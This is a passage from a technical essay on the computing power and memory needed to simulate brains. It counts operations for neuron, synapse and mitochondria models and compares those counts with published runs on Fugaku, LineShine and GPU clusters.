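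Averaging causes errors when neighbouring synapses differ. In the five-spike example, suppose half the terminals have a mitochondrion and the train continues until release is steady. Giving every terminal the average release of 14% per spike would produce the right total, but that figure would be about 22% too high for terminals with a mitochondrion and 15% too low for the others. The network's average activity might look normal even though the simulation got particular pathways, or the synapses that learning strengthens, wrong. Comparing individual synapses would reveal the error.

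Like a small spine, a mitochondrion can hold too few molecules of a substance for concentration equations to work. The mitochondrion that Garcia and colleagues reconstructed has a volume of 0.04 cubic micrometres, and its innermost space takes up about half of that. At 2 millimolar, this space holds about 25,000 ATP molecules, a number whose random variation is typically less than 1%, but at 100 nanomolar it holds only about one free calcium ion. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model. When the equations fail in this way, repeated runs of a molecular simulation vary much more than the reduced model does, or have a different average. Adding random noise to the reduced model may fix the variation, but if the average is wrong, the equations need to change. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists a molecular simulator for neurons, STEPS 4.0, which could provide such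 comparisons for small parts of a cell, though it would need far more compute than the reduced model.

A reduced description can also fail in conditions outside those used to fit it. Loss of oxygen is an extreme case, since it can remove the voltage across the mitochondrion's inner membrane that drives ATP production. When Garcia and colleagues set this voltage to zero in their simulation, the mitochondrion stopped supplying ATP. A model with a fixed supply would keep providing ATP at the same rate.

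During a seizure, a neuron can receive so much input that its voltage stays high and it stops firing. An ordinary LIF neuron would keep firing faster as its input grew. Fardet and Levina reproduced this loss of firing with a second model that includes both energy and adaptation. They matched the model to a real cell's recording, which a standard adaptive model could not fit.

Ageing is harder to detect because it changes many rates by small amounts. Farina and colleagues simulated it by altering enzymes, fuel levels and other parts of metabolism. ATP fell most in the middle layers of the cortex, by about 0.15 millimolar in layer 4, where firing also increased most. A model fitted to young tissue would probably show its largest errors there. This pattern partly reflects the density of mitochondria that the researchers assigned to each layer. They also left out the effects of age on the neurons'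 shape and ion channels.

A network's background firing can look normal even when its energy supply is failing. Fardet and Levina gradually reduced the energy available to a network of 1,000 neurons and adjusted its synapses and thresholds to compensate, as a living brain might. Background firing stayed at about 2 spikes per second, with almost the same irregularity. When they tripled the external input for a quarter of a second, the healthy network fired continuously, but the weakened one fired in separate bursts.

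## Counting the operations for a whole brain

The operations in a whole-brain simulation go mainly to updating neurons and synapses. To estimate the total $F$, in FLOP/s, a modeller multiplies the number of parts of each kind by the operations needed to update one part once, and by the updates per second:

$$F = N_n\,C\,k_n\,f_n + N_s\,k_s\,f_s.$$

The first term covers the neurons. $N_n$ is the number of neurons, $C$ is the number of compartments in each, $k_n$ is the number of operations needed to update one compartment, and $f_n$ is the number of updates per second, which is 10,000 for a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. The second term covers the $N_s$ synapses in the same way. In a time-driven simulation, $f_s$ equals $f_n$. In an event-driven one, $f_s$ is the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second. Each additional component in the model, such as mitochondria, adds another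 term of the same form.

### What one neuron costs

A common starting point is Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron models, whose figures Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce in their roadmap. Izhikevich counted 5 operations per simulated millisecond for an LIF neuron and 1,200 for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. Part of the difference comes from the time step. He assumed one update per millisecond for the LIF neuron and ten updates of 120 operations each for the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the LIF neuron would need 50 operations per millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley update also takes more operations because it changes four variables and calculates several exponentials, each of which Izhikevich counted as ten operations.

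Both figures are for a single compartment with no synapses. They also give little information about accuracy, which is why Skocik and Long revised them in 2014. Zanichelli and colleagues draw on both papers to give ranges of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for an LIF neuron and from a few hundred to well over 1,000 for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

The revision matters most for Izhikevich's own model, a point neuron with two state variables that can fire in bursts and other patterns. It takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse steps, but its behaviour changes with the step size, and an accurate run can take hundreds or thousands. When the spike times have to be right, it may therefore need about as many operations as Hodgkin–Huxley, even though it appears to need at least 30 times fewer.

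### Scaling up to 86 billion neurons

At Izhikevich's figure of 5 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond, 86 billion LIF neurons need about 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The same number of single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons need about 10^17 FLOP/s. This rises to about 5 × 10^17 with five compartments per neuron and about 10^20 with a thousand.

These totals leave out the currents between compartments, which add little. In the coupling equation given earlier, each neighbour requires a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, so two neighbours add 6 operations to a 120-operation update.

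The choice of ion channels makes a bigger difference. A passive segment, with only a leak and two neighbours, needs about 11 operations per step. If all thousand compartments were passive, the total would be about 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^20. The layer 5 cell that Beniaguev and colleagues copied has 12 types of channel in its dendrites, so a segment containing all of them would need more operations than a standard Hodgkin–Huxley compartment.

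Giving every neuron a thousand compartments is also wasteful. Roughly four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have only a few short dendrites. If only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum had a thousand compartments, the total would fall to about 2 × 10^19.

Cutting branches into shorter segments can increase the number of operations faster than the number of segments. Halving a segment's length makes its coupling to its neighbours four times as strong. A program that calculates each new voltage from its neighbours' old values then needs time steps about a quarter as long to stay stable. With twice as many segments, it performs about eight times as many operations. Simulators such as NEURON avoid this problem by solving for all the voltages in a cell together.

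A network trained to imitate a neuron needs about as much compute as a modest compartment model. Branch-ELM uses each of its 8,104 parameters roughly once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That comes to about 16,000 operations per simulated millisecond, the same as 13 or 14 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Simulating every neuron in the brain this way in real time would take about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

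### Synapses

If the brain has 10^14 synapses and each update takes 10 operations, updating every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds requires 10^14 × 10 × 10,000, or 10^19 FLOP/s. Updating each synapse only when a spike arrives, at an average of one spike per second, requires 10^15 FLOP/s.

By these counts, a neuron has about 1,200 synapses. Simulating the neuron as a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes 1.2 million operations per second. Simulating its synapses takes about 120 million with time-driven updates, 100 times as many as the compartment, but only about 12,000 with event-driven updates, a hundredth as many as the compartment.

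Synaptic currents that decay at the same rate can share one running total in each compartment, so the program doesn't need to update every synapse continually, even though a spike affects the receiving cell for several milliseconds or longer. When a spike arrives, the program adds that synapse's strength to the total, which then decays as a single variable. NMDA receptors can share a total too, because their magnesium block depends only on the local voltage, so the program can apply it to the sum.

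Ten operations is too few for an event-driven synapse with short-term plasticity. The Tsodyks–Markram equations need two exponentials and about a dozen simpler operations per spike, or roughly 32 operations if each exponential counts as ten, as Izhikevich assumes. Even so, the total for the brain is only about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at one spike per second.

Long-term plasticity could need far more compute. Graupner and Brunel's rule responds to spikes in both the sending and receiving neurons, which doubles the number of updates. If the calcium also depends on the local voltage, as it does in a compartment model, the program has to update it step by step while its level is raised and can't skip ahead to the next spike. For illustration, suppose the calcium stays raised for 100 milliseconds after each spike, and that each synapse has one arriving spike and one spike in the receiving neuron per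 second. The synapse then needs time-driven updates for a fifth of the time, which takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s across the brain, or 2,000 times as much as the basic event-driven synapses.

The number of synapses is uncertain. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that a simulation averaging 600 synapses per neuron has five to ten times fewer than a real brain. That implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, or about 2.6 to 5.2 × 10^14 in total. The compute estimated here for synapses would rise in proportion.

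The table combines the neuron and synapse costs, using 10^14 synapses and 10 operations per synaptic update. All figures are in FLOP/s.

| Neuron model | Neurons alone | With event-driven synapses | With synapses updated every 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 4.3 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1 compartment | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 5.2 × 10^17 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
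| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

Choosing LIF neurons over five-compartment ones leaves the operation count almost unchanged when synapses are time-driven, but reduces it by a factor of about 360 when they are event-driven. Running time may fall by less, since *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) identifies memory bandwidth and network delays as severe bottlenecks for every type of model as networks grow.

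### A mistake to avoid

The compute for neurons and synapses should be added, and multiplying the two gives a far larger number. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, multiplied the 135,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, and estimated about 10^9 synaptic events per second. To allow for detailed neurons, Collins then multiplied this by 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s, Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and got 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

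But simulating one neuron for a whole second takes 1.2 million operations, however many spikes arrive. By the formula, the fly's neurons need 135,000 × 1.2 million, or 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Its synapses, at 10 operations per event, add about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Collins's total is almost 7,000 times higher. Checking the units would have caught the error, because multiplying operations per second by events per second does not give operations per second.

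Collins wanted to allow for neurons with many compartments, while Izhikevich's figure covers only one. But even with 1,000 compartments per neuron, simulating the fly's neurons would take only about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

### Adding mitochondria

The extra operations per second for simulating mitochondria are the number of mitochondria, times the variables in each, times the operations per variable at each update, times the updates per second. Nobody has reliable values for all four factors, so the following numbers are illustrative.

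This estimate assumes 5 × 10^13 mitochondria, or one for every two synapses. That roughly matches Kwon and colleagues' finding that half of cultured cortical terminals contain a mitochondrion, but it leaves out the mitochondria in dendrites and cell bodies. The estimate also assumes 20 variables per mitochondrion, about as many as in the equations Garcia and colleagues used, and 10 operations to update each variable. Updating every mitochondrion once then takes 5 × 10^13 × 20 × 10, or 10^16, operations.

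| How the simulation represents mitochondria | Updates per second | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Different fixed parameters for synapses with and without one | None | None |
| One energy variable per stretch of dendrite (10^12 stretches) | 10 | 10^14 |
| One variable per mitochondrion | 10 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 20 variables per mitochondrion | 10 | 10^17 |
| 20 variables per mitochondrion | 10,000 | 10^20 |
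| 50,000 individual molecules per mitochondrion | 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The second row assumes that each stretch serves 100 synapses, within the range of 30 to 300 spines mentioned earlier. The last row assumes 10 operations per molecule for each one-microsecond step. Simulating individual atoms would take even more operations. Zanichelli and colleagues write that such simulations typically cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, even for small systems such as ion channels.

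Every row includes the effects of mitochondria in some form, but the compute they add ranges from zero to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The two rows with 20 variables differ by a factor of a thousand only because they use different time steps.

How much difference an extra 10^17 FLOP/s makes depends on the rest of the simulation. It would multiply the compute needed for a network of LIF neurons with event-driven synapses by about 70. With five-compartment neurons, it would add 19%, and the total would be below 10^18 FLOP/s. With a thousand compartments per neuron, it would add 0.1%.

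Ten updates per second is a reasonable rate for ATP, since Farina and colleagues updated their metabolic model that often. It is too slow for calcium at a busy terminal, because calcium inside the mitochondria at the calyx of Held took only 47 milliseconds to reach half its peak. A program could update two calcium variables every 5 milliseconds and leave the other 18 at ten updates per second. Simulating the mitochondria would then take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with 2 × 10^18 if all 20 variables used the 5-millisecond step.

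The weakest assumption is probably the 10 operations per variable. The run by Farina and colleagues showed that metabolic equations can take substantial computing time even with long time steps. If each variable needed 1,000 operations per update, simulating the mitochondria would require 10^19 FLOP/s at ten updates per second.

### The two scenarios of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues followed Skocik and Long's method of counting operations to estimate the compute for two kinds of simulation. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario has LIF neurons, and synapses whose current rises and then decays smoothly after each spike. Their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and Tsodyks–Markram synapses. They cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for the view that two to five compartments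 are enough in many situations to capture how the dendrites interact with the cell body.

A whole-brain simulation could need more operations than in either scenario. Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, glia (the brain's support cells) and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues add that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron or more.

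Schons's team found that, with time-driven updates, a single modern GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, could simulate a worm or fly brain. A mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain a very large one. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates the requirement at about 5–10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse and about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human. Schons converts these figures to about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, using the simplest neuron models.

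The human figure is the same as the 10^19 FLOP/s calculated above for time-driven synapses, probably not by coincidence. Even with 0.1-millisecond steps, 86 billion LIF neurons need only about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so synapses must account for nearly all of a total near 10^19. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that synapses often dominate the computation, although researchers have published much less about the computation needed for synapse models than for neuron models.

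The mouse figures are less consistent. A figure caption in the report gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron and a total of around 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times lower than the website's total. The caption's numbers are consistent with each other, since 70 million neurons at those rates need between 2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The two totals may differ because the caption counts mainly neurons. The website gives a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain volume of 420–460 cubic millimetres, which implies about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. Updating each synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, with two to five operations per update, would take about as many operations per second as the website's total.

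Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated that event-driven synapses reduce the compute by several orders of magnitude in both scenarios. The table above supports this for LIF neurons but not for five-compartment ones, which still need updates at every step and so set a minimum of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Event-driven synapses can therefore reduce a total of 10^19 FLOP/s by at most about 20-fold. With a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron that needs only 300 operations per millisecond, the minimum would be 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and the largest reduction about 80-fold. A larger reduction would be possible only if time-driven synapses needed well over 10^19 FLOP/s to begin with.

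The benefit of event-driven simulation can shrink in densely connected networks with high firing rates, because managing so many events takes extra computation. The operation count doesn't include that work. By the formula, event-driven synapses would still need only 10^17 FLOP/s at 100 spikes per second.

Another assumption is that the operations use 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster than more precise ones. These could be too coarse for variables that change slowly, because near 1.4 a 16-bit number can change only in steps of about 0.001. Suppose ATP is 0.15 millimolar below a resting level of 1.4 millimolar and recovers with a time constant of 10 seconds. In 0.1 milliseconds, it should rise by 0.0000015 millimolar, but rounding would erase that change, so ATP updated at this interval would never recover. Over 100 milliseconds, it should rise by 0.0015 millimolar, which is large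 enough to register. Updating ATP less often would therefore be more accurate here and take less compute, though storing and adding the variable in 32 bits would also solve the rounding problem.

### Which input matters most

A modeller can find the most important input by changing one input at a time. The table's baseline has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, event-driven synapses and no mitochondria, and it requires 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

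| Change | New total (FLOP/s) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LIF neurons instead | 1.4 × 10^15 | 360 times lower |
| 1,000 compartments per neuron | 1.0 × 10^20 | 200 times higher |
| Mitochondria with 20 variables, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.0 × 10^20 | 190 times higher |
| Synapses updated every 0.1 ms | 1.1 × 10^19 | 20 times higher |
| Neuron time step of 0.025 ms | 2.1 × 10^18 | 4 times higher |
| Mitochondria with 20 variables, updated 10 times a second | 6.2 × 10^17 | 19% higher |
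| 10 spikes per second instead of 1 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 2% higher |
| Five times as many synapses | 5.2 × 10^17 | 1% higher |

The operation count depends most on the neuron model, the number of compartments and, for anything as numerous as synapses or mitochondria, the time step. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's own total for a simulation with ion channels and compartments as 10^22, which is 100 times the thousand-compartment figure here.

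The order changes with the starting point. If the program updates every synapse at every step, five times as many synapses would raise the total almost fivefold instead of by 1%. In that case, going from five compartments to a thousand raises it only 11-fold. So a better count of human synapses would hardly change the estimate for an event-driven simulation of this kind, but it could raise the estimate for a time-driven one from 10 exaflops to 50.

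## Checking the count against simulations that have been run

A count of operations covers only the arithmetic in a model's equations. A real program does other work too, and measurements from a finished run show how much that adds. If a program sustains $R$ operations per second, takes $S$ seconds of computer time per simulated second, and simulates $N$ neurons, then each neuron uses

$$\frac{R \times S}{N}$$

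operations per simulated second. All three values have to come from the same run, and $R$ has to be the speed the program reached, not the machine's peak.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

For compartment models, the most useful run is the mouse cortex simulation that the Allen Institute announced in 2025. Its full reference appears in University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), which credits Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Feng and colleagues report that it ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told the news site GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that a simulated second took no more than 32 seconds. Each neuron therefore used about

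$$\frac{7.31 \times 10^{15} \times 32}{9 \times 10^6} = 2.6 \times 10^{10}$$

operations per simulated second. By the counting formula, even a neuron with 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments needs only 1.2 × 10^9, so the measured figure is more than 20 times higher.

The gap is probably larger than that, because most of these compartments seem to be simple. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the simulator used on Fugaku, the main ion channels sit around the cell body. If a neuron has 300 compartments, nearly all passive, and the program updates its roughly 2,900 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, the formula gives about 3 × 10^8 operations per simulated second. With steps of 0.025 milliseconds, it gives about 1.3 × 10^9. The measured figure is 20 to 80 times higher than these estimates.

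One possible explanation is that the program does the same calculation in every compartment, whether or not the compartment has channels. The University of Electro-Communications says in its Japanese release that the model has 15 types of ion channel. If calculating all of them took 900 operations per compartment, then updating 300 compartments every 0.025 milliseconds would take about 1.1 × 10^10 operations per simulated second. Adding the synapses would bring the total within about a factor of two of the measurement. This is a guess about the program, but a choice that makes code simpler or faster can also multiply the number of operations.

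Using a machine's peak speed for $R$ gives a much worse estimate. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of 10,073 neurons, some with more than 700 compartments. Simulating one second took about two hours on a supercomputer with a peak of 5.16 petaflop/s. At that peak, each neuron would have used 3.7 × 10^15 operations per simulated second, 140,000 times the figure from Fugaku. A few hundred extra compartments can't explain that difference. The researchers ran more than 100,000 simulations, so each one may have used only a small part of the machine.

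### Scaling up to a human brain

Multiplying the Fugaku figure by the number of neurons in a larger brain gives a first estimate for that brain. The last column of the table assumes that Fugaku would have enough memory for each model and would still sustain 7.31 petaflop/s.

| Simulated tissue | Neurons | FLOP/s for real time | Fugaku's time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 2.3 × 10^17 | 32 seconds |
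| Macaque brain | 6 billion | 1.6 × 10^20 | 6 hours |
| Human cortex | 16 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 16 hours |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 85 hours |

Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a macaque brain could fit on all of Fugaku. He was referring to capacity, not speed. By this estimate, simulating a minute of the monkey's brain activity would take about two weeks.

The human cortex figure is rough because it is calculated as if a human cortical neuron needed the same computation as a mouse one. Human pyramidal cells have larger dendrites, so they would probably need more compartments. The number of neurons also varies between sources. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* puts 16 billion in the cortex, while GeekWire gives 21 billion. Using the higher count would raise the estimate to 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

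A bigger problem is that the whole-brain figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s treats every neuron like the branched cortical cells simulated on Fugaku. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are granule cells, which are far simpler. If each cerebellar neuron had five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, the formula would give about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for all of them. Even if a real program used 80 times as many operations, they would add less than a tenth to the cortex's total. A simulation that matched the detail to the cell type might therefore need closer to 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

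Both figures also exclude whatever the model omits. Arkhipov lists plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as missing. The branches are simplified too. The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* explains that models of this type have their ionic conductances at the cell body, fitted to the cell's responses to a steady current of a single strength. Neulite supports only one kind of synapse, whose current rises and decays smoothly, so it lacks the magnesium block needed to produce NMDA spikes. The run therefore used hundreds of compartments per neuron without simulating the dendritic events that are the strongest reason for having them.

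Mitochondria would add very little arithmetic to a simulation like this if the program updated them slowly. Under the earlier assumptions, with 20 variables per mitochondrion and ten updates a second, they would add 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s to the mouse cortex simulation, about 0.01% of what it already uses. If the metabolic equations needed 1,000 operations per variable instead of 10, they would add about 1%.

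### Point neurons on far less hardware

A point-neuron model of similar size shows how much of Fugaku's work came from the detail inside each cell. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) simulates 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, each as a patch of one square millimetre. The network has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex model. It took about 15 seconds per simulated second on 32 GPUs, while the mouse cortex model took 32 seconds on 145,728 Fugaku nodes. Each of these GPUs is several times as fast as a Fugaku node, but that explains only a small part of the difference in the number of processors needed.

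Researchers have run point-neuron networks with as many neurons as the human brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs. RIKEN, which operates Fugaku, also describes human-scale simulations on that machine using a program called MONET. In 2026, Feng and colleagues ran a network on LineShine with 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan model.

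The main computation in the LineShine run took about 2,900 seconds at 24.44 petaflop/s, or roughly 7 × 10^19 operations. Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so we cannot calculate the operations per simulated second, which depend heavily on that number.

| If the run covered | Slowdown factor | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,900 | 7 × 10^19 |
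| 10 seconds | 290 | 7 × 10^18 |
| 100 seconds | 29 | 7 × 10^17 |
| 2,900 seconds | 1 | 2.4 × 10^16 |

The run still provides a weak check on the count. For LIF neurons with event-driven synapses, the formula gave 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 5 × 10^15 if the neurons use 0.1-millisecond steps. The program used more operations than that, unless the simulation ran several times faster than a living brain, which seems very unlikely. Higher firing rates and the random background input to each neuron could explain some of the excess.

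A slowdown factor is hard to interpret without the firing rate, because event-driven programs do more work when neurons fire more often. *Digital Twin Brain* describes an IBM simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and 0.9 trillion synapses that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing. At an average of 5 spikes per second, the same network on the same machine would have run about 3,200 times slower.

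Golosio and colleagues also projected that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of a human cortex, on JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany. The largest network they actually ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For bigger networks, they had four processes build their shares of the full network and measured the memory each one used, without simulating any activity. That is a reasonable way to predict whether a network will fit in memory, but it doesn't measure how fast the network would run.

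### Running out of memory

A simulation has to fit all of a network's synapses in memory. Golosio and colleagues found that in very large networks, GPU memory use depends largely on the number of connections, while the neurons' own parameters take up a negligible amount. They expect the same to hold for neurons with several compartments. Extra detail inside neurons therefore adds mostly arithmetic, while extra detail at synapses also adds a lot of memory use.

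Dividing the memory of a machine by the number of synapses gives an upper limit on what each synapse could use.

| Network | Memory | Synapses | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 1.6 billion neurons | 144 terabytes | 0.89 trillion | 162 |
| Golosio and colleagues' largest run | 66 terabytes | 2.6 trillion | 25 |
| LineShine, on the fewest nodes that could hold the whole brain | 2.7 petabytes | 100 trillion | 27 |
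| JUPITER, projected | 2.3 petabytes | 100 trillion | 23 |

The LineShine row includes both the fast memory and the slower main memory on 4,608 nodes. The JUPITER row includes only the memory attached to its GPUs. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) gives this as 96 gigabytes on each of 23,536 chips.

About 25 bytes per synapse is enough to store its target, strength and delay, with some left over for the program's other data, but leaves little room for chemistry. Describing the chemistry with twenty 4-byte variables would take 80 bytes per synapse, or 8 petabytes for 100 trillion synapses. That is more than the roughly 5.4 petabytes of fast memory in El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory and 11.6 petabytes of slower memory, so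 the variables would fit in the slower memory but take longer to access.

Updating a variable less often saves arithmetic but no storage, since the program has to keep the value between updates. The slow variables in mitochondria therefore added little to the operation count but still take up as much memory as if they were updated at every step.

| What the program stores | Memory for a human brain |
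|---|---|
| One energy variable per stretch of dendrite (10^12 stretches) | 4 terabytes |
| One bit per synapse, for whether it has a mitochondrion | 12.5 terabytes |
| One variable per mitochondrion (5 × 10^13 mitochondria) | 200 terabytes |
| 20 variables per mitochondrion | 4 petabytes |
| 20 variables per synapse | 8 petabytes |

Adding 20 slow variables per mitochondrion to a simulation with five-compartment neurons would require only 19% more operations, but the variables alone would exceed JUPITER's GPU memory. The memory needed would therefore be a stronger reason to combine variables than the added operations.

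Some programs avoid storing synapses. Feng and colleagues' method regenerates a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires. It gives a random number generator a fixed seed, so the generator always produces the same targets, strengths and delays. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Golosio and colleagues say that the Fudan team's program also runs without storing information about individual synapses.

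Regenerating synapses from a seed works only if they never change. If learning strengthens a synapse, the seed will still produce the old value, so the program has to store the new one. Storing a single 4-byte strength for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 400 terabytes, which large machines can hold, but the variables that a plasticity rule needs add to that. A copy of a particular person's brain would need stored strengths even without learning, because random numbers can't reproduce the strengths that the person's experience produced.

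### Waiting for data

Even when the variables fit in memory, the processor may spend most of its time waiting for them. Each LineShine node can do about 120 trillion operations per second but can move only about 8 trillion bytes per second to and from its fast memory, so it could do about 15 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Updating a 4-byte variable moves 8 bytes, because the node has to read the old value and write the new one. If the update takes fewer than about 120 operations, the processors will be idle part of the time.

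Suppose a program updates 20 variables at each of 100 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, with 10 operations per variable. Each simulated second would require 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take LineShine about 73 seconds at peak speed. The program would also have to move 1.6 × 10^20 bytes, which would take about 880 seconds even if all the variables fitted in fast memory. An estimate of the running time based on arithmetic alone would be too low by a factor of 12.

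At ten updates per second, the program would move 1.6 × 10^17 bytes per simulated second, just within what LineShine's fast memory could deliver in real time. Longer time steps therefore solve the problem of moving the data, but they don't reduce the memory needed to store it.

Event-driven synapses create a different difficulty, which Feng and colleagues describe as a limit set mainly by memory. When a spike arrives, the program looks up the synapses it affects and adds their strengths to the receiving neurons, which may be scattered across memory. The program does only a little arithmetic for each lookup. Feng and colleagues sped up this stage by putting the synapses in the fastest memory and fetching the next ones before the processor needed them.

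Spikes also have to travel between nodes. In the LineShine simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, but the network links work at close to full speed only for packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues estimate that messages that small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity, so their program bundles messages going in the same direction. Because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon, a simulated spike may not be due at its target for another 75 steps, and the program can send it while the processors work on something else. Together, these two techniques made the simulation 59 to 262% faster than standard methods did.

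Hiding communication behind computation works only while there is enough computation. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, scaling from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes was 93% efficient, but at 18,432 nodes efficiency fell to 71% because each node had less to compute while messages took as long as before. Doubling the number of nodes therefore won't necessarily halve the run time.

LineShine's results on other work show that its speed on the brain simulation is limited by the problem, not the processors. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that the machine sustained 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, a standard test that solves a very large set of equations. Linpack reached about 80% of the machine's peak, compared with about 1% for the brain simulation, because it does many operations on each number it fetches. The Fugaku run also stayed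 below 2% of that machine's rated speed, although its neurons needed much more arithmetic.

Comparing the FLOP/s a brain simulation needs with a machine's peak FLOP/s can therefore mislead by a factor of 50 or more. At the 1% efficiency of the LineShine run, a simulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would require a machine with a peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s to run in real time. Better software or faster memory could raise that efficiency. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly name memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

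### Simulating the molecules

Molecular simulations are harder to check this way. A program such as STEPS 4.0, the simulator on the Blue Brain Project's list, divides a cell into small volumes and uses random numbers to decide when molecules react or move between volumes. The amount of computation depends on how many of these events happen, so there is no fixed number of operations per step to compare with a run.

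At 2 millimolar, a cubic micrometre holds about 1.2 million ATP molecules, so a neuron with a volume of 10,000 cubic micrometres would hold about 12 billion. If, for illustration, each molecule moves to a neighbouring volume 10,000 times a second and each move takes 10 operations, simulating the ATP in one neuron would take 1.2 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. That is about 46,000 times as many as a whole neuron took on Fugaku.

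For the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Even at its Linpack speed, LineShine would take 100 days to simulate one second. A program can reduce the work by moving many molecules in a single calculation, which is reasonable for a substance as plentiful as ATP, but it would still have to handle every other molecule and all the reactions. I think an estimate of this kind could be off by more than a factor of a hundred.

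### Whether the activity is right

None of these runs shows that the simulated activity matches a particular brain. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong, and described the result as evidence of technical feasibility. The simulation used real data on cell shapes and on the connections between regions, but Neulite places individual synapses at random within the modeller's rules. By default, Neulite drives the neurons with a constant current instead of the signals a living cortex would receive from the senses and the rest of the brain.

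The human-scale network on LineShine is further from modeling any individual's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 20,000 small regions and how likely those regions were to connect. The program then drew each synapse's strength and delay at random. The scans could come from one person, but they contain no information about single synapses. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

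To illustrate the results, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four regions, under settings meant to represent a normal brain and one with epilepsy. The normal network fired more steadily, which makes sense, but this only compares two simulations with each other. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow, and hope that better models of how neural activity affects blood flow will connect the two.

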